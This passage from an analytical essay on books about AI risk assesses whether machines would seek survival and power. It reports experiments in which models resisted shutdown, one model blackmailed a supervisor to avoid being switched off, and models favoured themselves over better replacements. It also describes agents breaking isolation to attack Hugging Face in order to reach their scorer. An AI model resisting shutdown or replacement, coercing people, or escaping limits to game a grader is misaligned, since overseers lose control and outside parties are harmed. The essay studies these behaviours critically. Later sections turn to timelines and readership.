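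The paperback came out in January 2021 as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hachette priced it at £10.99, compared with £16.99 for the hardback. Chivers then wrote *How to Read Numbers* (2021), with David Chivers, about statistics in the news, and *Everything Is Predictable* (2024), about Bayes' theorem, the rule rationalists try to follow when revising probabilities. His later books are more about the community's methods than about its fear of AI.

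## Would a capable machine seek survival and power?

Barrat, the MIRI authors and Chivers all rely on Omohundro's claim that a machine pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep running and to gather resources. Pinker and LeCun reject this claim. They say that people want to survive and dominate because evolution made them that way, and that engineers don't have to build such desires into a machine. This is the most important disagreement among the books, because a machine that doesn't resist being switched off is much less dangerous, however capable it is.

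### The argument, premise by premise

Imagine a machine whose job is to keep the plants in a greenhouse alive until September. It has a reason to avoid being switched off if four things are true:

1. It has a lasting goal. It cares about the plants in September, not just about answering the next question.
2. It models the future, including the effects of its own actions.
3. It sees that if somebody switches it off in July, the plants will die.
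4. Nothing else in its goal outweighs this, such as a wish to do what its owner asks.

None of these involves fear or ambition. The same reasoning applies to resources, since a second water tank would also make the plants more likely to survive.

Whether the machine resists depends heavily on the last two premises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine scores 10 points if the plants survive, loses 3 for defying its owner, and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the plants alive if it stays on. If nobody else would water them, defiance is worth an average of 6 points and switching off is worth nothing, so the machine resists. If a neighbour would take over with an 80 per cent chance of success, staying on adds only 1 point, less than the 3-point penalty, so the machine lets its owner switch it off. But if the plants were worth 100 points, staying on would add 10 points,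 and the machine would resist again.

| Premise | Who denies it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal | Dennett, Deutsch | Dennett wants tools without goals of their own; Deutsch thinks a truly creative mind could question any goal |
| Model of the future | Brooks, for the machines of his time | He thought nothing yet built was as capable as an insect |
| Shutdown prevents the goal | Nobody in these books | It is false whenever someone else will finish the job |
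| Nothing outweighs it | LeCun, Russell | LeCun expects training to instil good values; Russell would keep the machine unsure what people want |

Pinker and LeCun's objection about evolution isn't in the table because it denies none of the premises. It is an argument against a machine wanting survival for its own sake, not against it wanting survival as a means to a goal. Pinker also remarks that a machine without human help would be a brain in a vat, but that concerns whether the machine could resist, not whether it would have a reason to.

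### Marcus and the chess computer

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2013) raised an early objection in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?*, a *New Yorker* review that the Oxford Martin School republished. Marcus mostly agreed with Barrat and wrote that Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried". But he called it a "glib presumption" that a robot clever enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship, noting that Deep Blue was good enough to beat Kasparov but had never shown "the slightest interest in acquiring resources".

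This is a fair criticism of Barrat, who often wrote as if any sufficiently complex system with a goal would have the drives. It is weaker against Omohundro. Deep Blue searched through chess positions, none of which could represent an engineer unplugging it. It therefore did not satisfy the second and third premises, so the argument gives no reason to expect that it would have protected itself.

Marcus then conceded that the goals of machines could change as they get smarter, and that once computers can reprogram and improve themselves, nobody can simply dismiss the risk that they will fight people for resources. Omohundro's argument does not depend on goals changing. His chess machine keeps the same goal but learns enough about the world to see what stands in the way of winning. Marcus kept to this middle position later. In PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's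 Her*, he said he was not sure that people should be afraid of robots, but not sure that they shouldn't be either, because nobody had proved that the machines would stay under control.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2013 both sides argued from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited LeCun and Pinker among those who suspected that the whole worry came from treating machines like humans.

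They study an optimal policy, which is a rule for acting that earns the highest possible score in a given environment. They keep the environment fixed, vary what earns the score, and count how often each action is best.

In a simplified case, a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six different orders, and being switched off gets the top score in two of them. In the other four, a robot that maximises its long-run score avoids the off switch. If there were 99 other places to end up, being switched off would come top in only 1 per cent of cases. The robot needs no special dislike of shutdown to avoid it, because shutdown is only one outcome and staying on can lead to many others.

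Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in one state can expect a score of 0.5. A robot that can choose the better of two states can expect about 0.67, so it has more power. In their larger example, the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is about to kill the player from one side. Under most possible rewards, staying alive is best over the long run, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

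The theorem shows that reasons to avoid shutdown can arise without evolution, hormones or any human trait. It does not show that the machines people build will act on those reasons, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge several of the gaps. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, while real trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe their whole surroundings. Also, "most" goals means most of the possible orders of scores, counted equally, but engineers do not choose goals at random. In the three-state example, they could deliberately pick one of the two orders under which being off is the robot's best option. Turner and colleagues reply that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify, which is again the value specification problem.

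Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later tried to extend the result to trained machines. They assumed that a machine is equally likely to have learned any of the scoring rules that would have worked best during training. In an unfamiliar situation, most of those rules favour avoiding shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption because what a system learns in familiar cases carries over to similar new ones. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake. He is right that today's models generalise this way, though imperfectly, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown.

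### From survival to catastrophe

Thorstad also argues that even a sound argument for self-preservation would not establish Barrat's conclusion. A machine may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and survival could help with one of them without helping with all of them together. Barrat's conclusion also concerns cases where the machine's actions would destroy humanity. That would badly set back many goals, so the machine would put its own survival first only if it cared little about people.

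Thorstad adds that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running in general and still stop when asked, because it can infer from the request that people expect something bad to happen. This is the idea behind Russell's uncertain machine. Thorstad concedes that his dog does not always do what he wants, but says it would not attack him.

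The dog is an overly favorable example for Thorstad's case, because people bred dogs for thousands of years to get on with them and can still put a disobedient dog on a lead. But his logical point is sound. Barrat's argument depends on a premise about how little the machine cares for people, which Barrat mostly took for granted.

Some engineers try to make the fourth premise false by design. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, trained software agents to collect coins in a small grid game without preferring a longer or shorter game. These agents did almost as well as possible in whatever time they had. But when pressing a button would extend the game from two steps to five, ordinary agents often pressed it to reach more coins, while the neutral agents pressed it only about half the time. Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends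 on how strongly real machines resist shutdown, and researchers have had some evidence about that since 2025.

### Tests of shutdown and replacement

In a test Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues ran similar crisis scenarios on 16 major models and found self-preserving behaviour.

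Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out two weaknesses in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues. The models sometimes justified their actions by their value to the company rather than their own interests. The scenario also made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, so a model looking for any solution would find that one. But Lynch and colleagues thought their results might be an underestimate because the setting was artificial.

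Thorstad regards another experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and told each one partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

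In the runs behind those figures, the models had instructions to solve the problems but none to allow the shutdown. When the experimenters added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. A clearer instruction, to comply even if this interrupted the task, reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. When the experimenters said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs.

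Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test on three leading models and explained exactly how to comply. The models stopped resisting. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could wipe and replace them. A machine that valued its own existence should have resisted harder, whereas one that cared only about the task could accept the shutdown because a better system would take over the work.

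Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for a more hidden preference. They showed each model the test scores of an AI system in use and of a proposed replacement, which scored about two percentage points higher on average. They then asked it to choose between the two twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement. If the model kept the old system in the first role but installed the new one in the second, its answer had changed only because of its role.

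Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it sided with itself in both roles |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |

Models playing the old system invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when playing the new one. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only marginally better, and it shrank with more reasoning. One OpenAI model's bias fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot.

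If the bias came from working out that survival serves a goal, longer reasoning should have strengthened it, because that conclusion takes some thought. The models seem instead to favor whichever side they are assigned. That would still be a fault in a system that helps decide on its own replacement, but it is not what Omohundro described. The range of scores also counts against the bias being inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more capable models tested and had the lowest rate.

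### Words without a motive

Language models can also produce talk of survival because they learn from human writing. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which longer, more suggestive prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that restricted how a model could speak about itself suppressed it in most of them. The paper attributes the effect to the amount of pleading and fear in human writing, which makes it an example of the role-play that Shanahan described.

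Some tests practically ask for a frightening answer. The main prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) announces a simulation, offers two choices, and tells the model to write both the "superficial" thoughts it would show users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever see. A novelist given those instructions would write a character with a secret, so a frightening answer is poor evidence of what the model would do when doing real work.

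Engineers can also train self-preserving behaviour into a model directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on example answers explaining why its continued operation mattered, then tested it in 36 new situations. As a university help-desk assistant, it kept recommending that staff leave it available during an account migration, even after the user repeatedly asked only for a short note. It did not refuse or deceive anyone. The model could have learned this from the examples without reasoning about any goal, so self-preserving behaviour can have a cause not covered in any of the books.

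Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reads the same kind of evidence as support for Omohundro. He says the behaviour comes from goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not from a survival instinct. The evidence supports him well in ruling out a survival instinct. His own account is one possible explanation, but imitation and confused instructions fit many of the results at least as well.

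Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious flaws, not that it is improbable. Only two of the studies tested it, both in acute crises. Neither looked at slower strategies such as gathering resources or hiding abilities, so they offer very little evidence about whether a machine would seek power.

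### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about whether a capable machine would seek power. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed the situation to test the agents' motives.

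METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), finds that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand the automated scorer that would mark the agents' work. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they wanted to pass anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not built that check.

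The investigators sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
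| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include survival. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results would help the others. One had a large budget left but decided that its chance of success was close to zero, so it might as well be useful.

Omohundro's argument can accommodate this, since an agent that cannot reach its goal has no further reason to survive. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials fit his prediction about resources better than anything in the laboratory tests. But his argument does not explain why agents worked on other agents' tasks with no benefit to their own. The investigators found many machines trying to pass a test, some to their own detriment, rather than the single self-protecting machine Barrat expected.

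The incident is also a problem for LeCun's position. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, a few raised ethical doubts, and one refused to take part. Training had given them some idea of what they should not do, but in most cases this did not outweigh the goal. The incident therefore gives Barrat's side some support on the fourth premise, though the evidence comes from machines with broken tasks and not from machines in ordinary use.

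Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. They used AI agents to sort the motives and had no time to check the results in detail. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training. METR had called for that kind of inquiry in July, before this investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's questions whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. If training had rewarded agents for passing by any means, the attack would show how a bad incentive spreads, but it would show much less about what capable machines do in general.

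### How to tell a drive from something else

Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from a single transcript, because a machine could make the same threat or commit the same break-in for any of these reasons. They would have to change one feature of the situation at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

| If the cause is | Resistance should disappear when | It should remain when |
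|---|---|---|
| Survival as a means to a goal | Another system will finish the job equally well | The wording and the character change but the goal does not |
| Survival valued for itself | Few ordinary changes are made | A better system will take over the work |
| Role-play | The drama is gone and the model has a different character | The goal changes but the story does not |
| Conflicting instructions | The orders say clearly which comes first | The story and character change but the orders stay unclear |
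| A badly set task | The task has an honest solution | The orders are clear but the task is still impossible |

By this standard, conflicting instructions explain most of the shutdown results, apart from Grok 4's. Role-play or loyalty to a role explains much of what happened in the replacement test, since many models resisted replacement even when a better system was ready to do the work. An impossible task probably explains a good part of the Hugging Face attack, and rerunning the same agents on solvable tasks would show how much.

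The evidence so far can be explained without assuming that machines value survival for its own sake. It is harder to rule out that they would seek survival and resources as means to a goal, as Omohundro proposed. This tendency would become more dangerous as machines took on longer tasks, because switching off a machine with a year of work left would prevent more of that work than switching off one with ten minutes left. The decisive test would give a capable machine a long-term goal, real resources and a real chance to keep them. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly run tests that realistic for the most dangerous abilities.

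## How soon, how suddenly, and what expert dates are worth

A machine that resists correction is more dangerous if it arrives before people have prepared for it, or if it improves faster than they can react. The books give very different dates for its arrival.

| Book | Date given | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | "In as little as a decade" from 2013 | The publisher's |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | This century, for superhuman machines | Muehlhauser's |
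| *Smarter Than Us* | None | |
| *The Technological Singularity* | None | |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | 2099 on average, from 2029 to 2200 | 18 of Ford's interviewees |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Within Chivers's children's lifetimes, for superintelligence | Paul Crowley's |

Barrat's publisher gave only an earliest date, which is hard to refute. By 2023 chatbots were famous but could not do the full range of human intellectual work. The publisher could still answer that it had said only what might happen. Barrat's later estimate of about 2030 is easier to check.

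### The predictions Armstrong collected

Armstrong left dates out of *Smarter Than Us* because he had already studied other people's. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI that two MIRI researchers had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the median answer from a poll of experts.

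Armstrong and Sotala then tested two old jokes about the field. One is that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the expected death. The other joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fit the data better. Of the 95 dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date 20 years away is convenient for predictors because it makes their work sound important but is unlikely to embarrass them during their current careers.

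Armstrong and Sotala also explained why even experts should be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. People develop good judgement at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whereas someone who predicts AGI for 2045 learns nothing useful for decades. The kind of work that remains also matters. Managers can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs an idea nobody has had. Many predictors argued that AI would come once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

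The paper's best-known finding, that experts' dates looked like everybody else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet did not sort people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each predictor had reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

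| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups seem to differ. This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. The clustering remains after the correction in every group except the last.

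### Who was asked, and what

Later polls have the same problem. In 2011 Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended a conference on AGI. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, which gave Barrat some support for an early date. But about 85 per cent thought AGI would be good for humankind, and Barrat went on to argue otherwise. The questions also let respondents define AGI however they liked.

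In the year of Ford's interviews, Future Timeline (2018) reported a poll from a conference on human-level AI in which nearly 40 per cent expected AGI in five to ten years and another 28 per cent within two decades. Only three of Ford's 18 guesses were that early. The Verge took Ford's average of 2099 to mean that AGI was "a comfortable distance away", while Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* pointed out that several of the same people thought it possible within 20 years.

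The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of people. In October 2023 AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, reports that the researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of being able to fully take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

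In the most recent large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 205 AI experts in April and May 2026. According to AIMultiple, the median forecasts, assuming that AGI does arrive, were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute put the median chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent, so the chance by 2050 without that assumption is nearer 40 per cent. The institute counts a machine as AGI only if it outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

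The headline dates in these last two surveys, 2047 and 2050, are each 24 years after the survey was taken. They could still be right, since people who keep predicting "about 20 years" will eventually be correct, but they are little help in deciding whether to prepare for 2035 or 2070. A change in the answers to the same question is more informative. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given AI Impacts a year before, and ChatGPT had come out in between. The researchers had evidently seen something they did not expect, which is also a reason to think their previous forecasts were poor.

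Shanahan and Armstrong were therefore right to leave dates out, although part of Armstrong's evidence was faulty. Muehlhauser was wrong to state as fact that superhuman machines would arrive this century, because a panel of experts still sees about a one in five chance that even AGI will not arrive by then.

### Counting the rewrites

Armstrong and Sotala also counted statements of the form "if A happens, then B will" as predictions. Barrat's account of the Busy Child is one of these, and people can examine it without waiting for a predicted date to arrive.

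His figures for the Busy Child are consistent, unlike those for the replicators. If the machine starts at human level and every rewrite improves it by the same 3 per cent, it reaches the thousandfold increase he describes after about 234 rewrites, or one every 12 minutes for two days. The calculation fails if later rewrites bring smaller gains.

| Size of each gain | After two days | Eventual limit |
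|---|---|---|
| Always 3 per cent | 1,000 times human level | None |
| 0.1 per cent smaller than the one before | About 480 times | Several trillion times |
| 1 per cent smaller than the one before | About 15 times | About 20 times |

In the last row, the second rewrite adds 2.97 per cent instead of 3, the third adds 2.94, and so on. With that small change, the total gain never passes twentyfold, instead of reaching a thousandfold. Engineers watching the machine would have trouble telling which case they were in, because after four hours it would have improved by 71 to 81 per cent in all three cases.

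The result also depends on the 12 minutes allowed for each rewrite. Developers now improve a large model mainly by running experiments and then training a successor, which takes far longer. If each 3 per cent gain took three months, the same 234 steps would take 58 years. But a cleverer machine might also work faster. If its speed rose by 3 per cent with every rewrite, the calculation would give infinite intelligence after about seven hours. Some physical limit would stop the machine before then, but the calculation does not show where. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement makes research more productive separately from the rate at which further improvement gets harder.

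Good, in a passage that Barrat quotes, thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. LeCun, by contrast, told Ford to expect friction at every stage. They disagree about how much each further round of effort will yield once the easy improvements are gone, and neither had measured it.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

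Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough attempt to measure it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Progress accelerates if making AI algorithms 1 per cent better speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting the help that better AI gives to researchers. If the speed-up is less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls.

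Barrat's steady 3 per cent every 12 minutes is on the boundary. Just below it, progress slows but need not stop. Even with diminishing returns, growth could be fast if rewrites really took minutes. For example, if the Busy Child's percentage gain per rewrite shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of its intelligence, it would still reach a thousand times its starting intelligence after about 2,000 rewrites, or two and a half weeks.

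To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort has roughly tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given ability. So 1 per cent more effort buys about 1 per cent more efficiency.
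2. A model needs about 15 per cent more efficiency to gain one point.
3. Each extra point must therefore add at least 15 per cent to research effort, or the process cannot sustain its own acceleration.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

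They think the engineers overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower still. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, well over the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which under their formula would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below even the average. Research effort may also have grown much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion is reasonable, but it could change with any of these inputs.

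Limited computing power could also slow AI research. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so a thousand new AI researchers at one laboratory might all have to wait for the same chips. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model needs two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI might accelerate first at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and improve more slowly at messier jobs.

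The evidence for acceleration is mostly about how much AI now contributes. In tests that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step in AI research than human researchers did 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. METR's survey of technical workers found productivity gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, smaller than those Anthropic reported. Both sets of productivity figures are workers' own estimates.

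METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of a few minutes. By March 2026 the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which means about eight doublings in three years. This is very fast, but people had months between doublings, while Barrat's engineers had less than five hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so they cannot reliably detect a further acceleration now, when detecting it would be most useful.

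So far LeCun has been closer than Barrat on suddenness, since improvement still depends on chips, experiments and staff. But Barrat and Good were right that AI would start to help build better AI, and the friction LeCun described may weaken as machines take over more of the research, so it is worth continuing to measure. Forecasters are as divided about this as about dates. In 2025 METR asked them for the chance that the pace of growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. Jack Clark of Anthropic has since given a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

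### A trial that could settle it

It is still unknown how much research a laboratory gains from a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this with a randomised trial. A laboratory could give some teams an older model and others a newer one, give every team the same computing power, and compare how much each team improves a real training run.

If teams' results typically varied by half, a trial comparing neighbouring models would need about 200 teams per model to have a good chance of detecting a 15 per cent difference. Between models five points apart, however, gains at the threshold would compound to a doubling, and about eight teams per model would be enough. A laboratory could repeat the trial with each new generation to see whether the gain per point was rising towards the threshold, but it would also have to keep re-estimating the threshold.

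Only the developers can do this, because outsiders lack the staff and the chips. Developers could also publish what they spend on running AI for research, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

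## How many people read each book

Nobody directly counts how many people read these books, but sales, bestseller lists, prizes, new editions, library copies and online ratings give some idea. Each measure misses some readers and includes some people who never opened the book.

### Sales, lists and editions

A sales figure from an author or publisher is the most direct evidence, but what it counts varies. Some publishers count copies sent to shops, which may be returned unsold. Others add together hardbacks, ebooks, audiobooks and translations. Services that track shop sales mostly record printed books. None of these totals measures how many buyers read the book or lent it to others.

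The size of a first printing is weaker evidence of readership. A blurb for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* on Litsy, a site where readers discuss books, gives an announced first printing of 25,000. Publishers announce these figures partly to impress booksellers, so the number suggests that Barrat's publisher had high hopes for the book but doesn't show how many copies it sold.

A bestseller list shows how fast a book sold in a particular week or month compared with others in its category, so a book that sells steadily for ten years may never appear on one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was on *The New York Times*'s list of science books, where it competed with far fewer books than on a general nonfiction list, but the blurb for the Portuguese edition, *Superinteligência*, mentions the newspaper's bestseller list without giving the category. A synopsis of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* on Bookshare,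 an online library, also calls it a *New York Times* best seller without naming the list. The blurb for *Architects of Intelligence* calls Ford a "New York Times bestselling author", but he had already written a bestseller, so the phrase doesn't mean that this book of interviews became one.

Prizes and lists of the year's best books record the taste of editors and critics. Four of the books appeared on such lists:

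| Book | Recognition mentioned by its publisher or reviewers |
|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* | *Huffington Post* Definitive Tech Book of 2013 |
| *Architects of Intelligence* | *Financial Times* best books of 2018 |
| *Life 3.0* | Books of the year in *The Times* and *The Daily Telegraph*; one of Barack Obama's favourite books of 2018 |
| *Possible Minds* | Second among *Inc.* magazine's business books for 2019 |

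The first comes from the audiobook edition of Barrat's book, and the praise for Tegmark comes from a blurb on the recommendation site Shepherd. The *Inc.* ranking appears in a review of Brockman's collection dated 2 May 2019, when most of that year's business books had not come out yet.

New editions and translations show that a publisher expected more buyers. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* did well by this measure. Its American paperback came out in 2015, the British edition followed in 2023, and there is an Italian translation, *La nostra invenzione finale*. On Goodreads, a website where readers track and rate books, *James Barrat* lists 22 editions of *Our Final Invention*, while *Nick Bostrom* lists only three of *Superintelligence*, but the site relies largely on volunteers to record editions.

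The volunteers' list of three translations of *Superintelligence* must be badly incomplete, because the Portuguese blurb claims that translations have appeared in more than ten countries. The list therefore doesn't show that Barrat's book had more editions. Bostrom's Goodreads biography mentions translations into 24 languages, but that figure covers all his writings.

Library catalogues show which libraries own a book, but usually not how often anyone borrows it. Universities often buy ebooks from academic publishers in bulk, so they may own a title that nobody there chose. Counting library copies would therefore probably overstate the readership of Shanahan's book, published by MIT Press, relative to that of Chivers's book, whose publisher sells mainly to general readers.

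### Ratings on Goodreads

Goodreads ratings provide a common measure for most of these books. Readers give a book between one and five stars, and the site combines the ratings for its different editions. In early 2026, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) had the most ratings. The figures for Chivers's book come from the page for *The Rationalists* (2019), the same book under another title.

| Book | Ratings | Written reviews | Average stars | Ratings per year since publication | Date of count (2026) |
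|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | 27,609 | 2,514 | 4.00 | 3,200 | 3 March |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | 21,107 | 1,996 | 3.85 | 1,800 | 24 February |
| *Human Compatible* (Russell) | 4,986 | 590 | 4.04 | 780 | 24 February |
| *Our Final Invention* (Barrat) | 3,927 | 479 | 3.72 | 320 | 24 February |
| *Possible Minds* (Brockman) | 835 | 122 | 3.77 | 120 | 24 March |
| *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford) | 665 | 89 | 4.07 | 91 | 13 March |
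| *The Technological Singularity* (Shanahan) | 590 | 71 | 3.82 | 56 | 24 February |
| *The AI Does Not Hate You* (Chivers) | 429 | 68 | 3.83 | 61 | 19 June |

The count for Chivers's book was made about three months after the others, which slightly favors it. Its page includes reviews from June 2019, when only the original edition existed, so the page probably combines ratings for both titles, though some ratings may be on another page. The table leaves out the two MIRI ebooks, which need a different measure.

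Goodreads can show different rating counts for the same book on different pages. Barrat's author page showed 3,911 ratings for *Our Final Invention* in late March, 16 fewer than the book's own page had shown a month earlier. Bostrom's author page showed 20,896 for *Superintelligence* in May, 211 fewer than that book's own page had shown. Goodreads may update the two kinds of page at different times or group editions differently. The differences are at most about 1 per cent, too small to affect any comparison between these books.

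Not all the lesser-known books had few readers. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* has more ratings than the books by Brockman, Ford, Shanahan and Chivers combined, which total 2,519. It also has nearly four-fifths as many as *Human Compatible* by Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. But *Our Final Invention* came out six years earlier, and *Human Compatible* has gained about two and a half times as many ratings a year, so Russell's book will probably stay ahead.

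Famous contributors did not guarantee readers either. The collections by Brockman and Ford include many well-known names, but each has less than a quarter of the ratings of a book by a documentary filmmaker. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* has 33 times as many ratings as *Possible Minds*, to which he contributed a chapter. *Life 3.0* also has more ratings than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and every other book in the table, even though the other authors argue with Bostrom more than with Tegmark.

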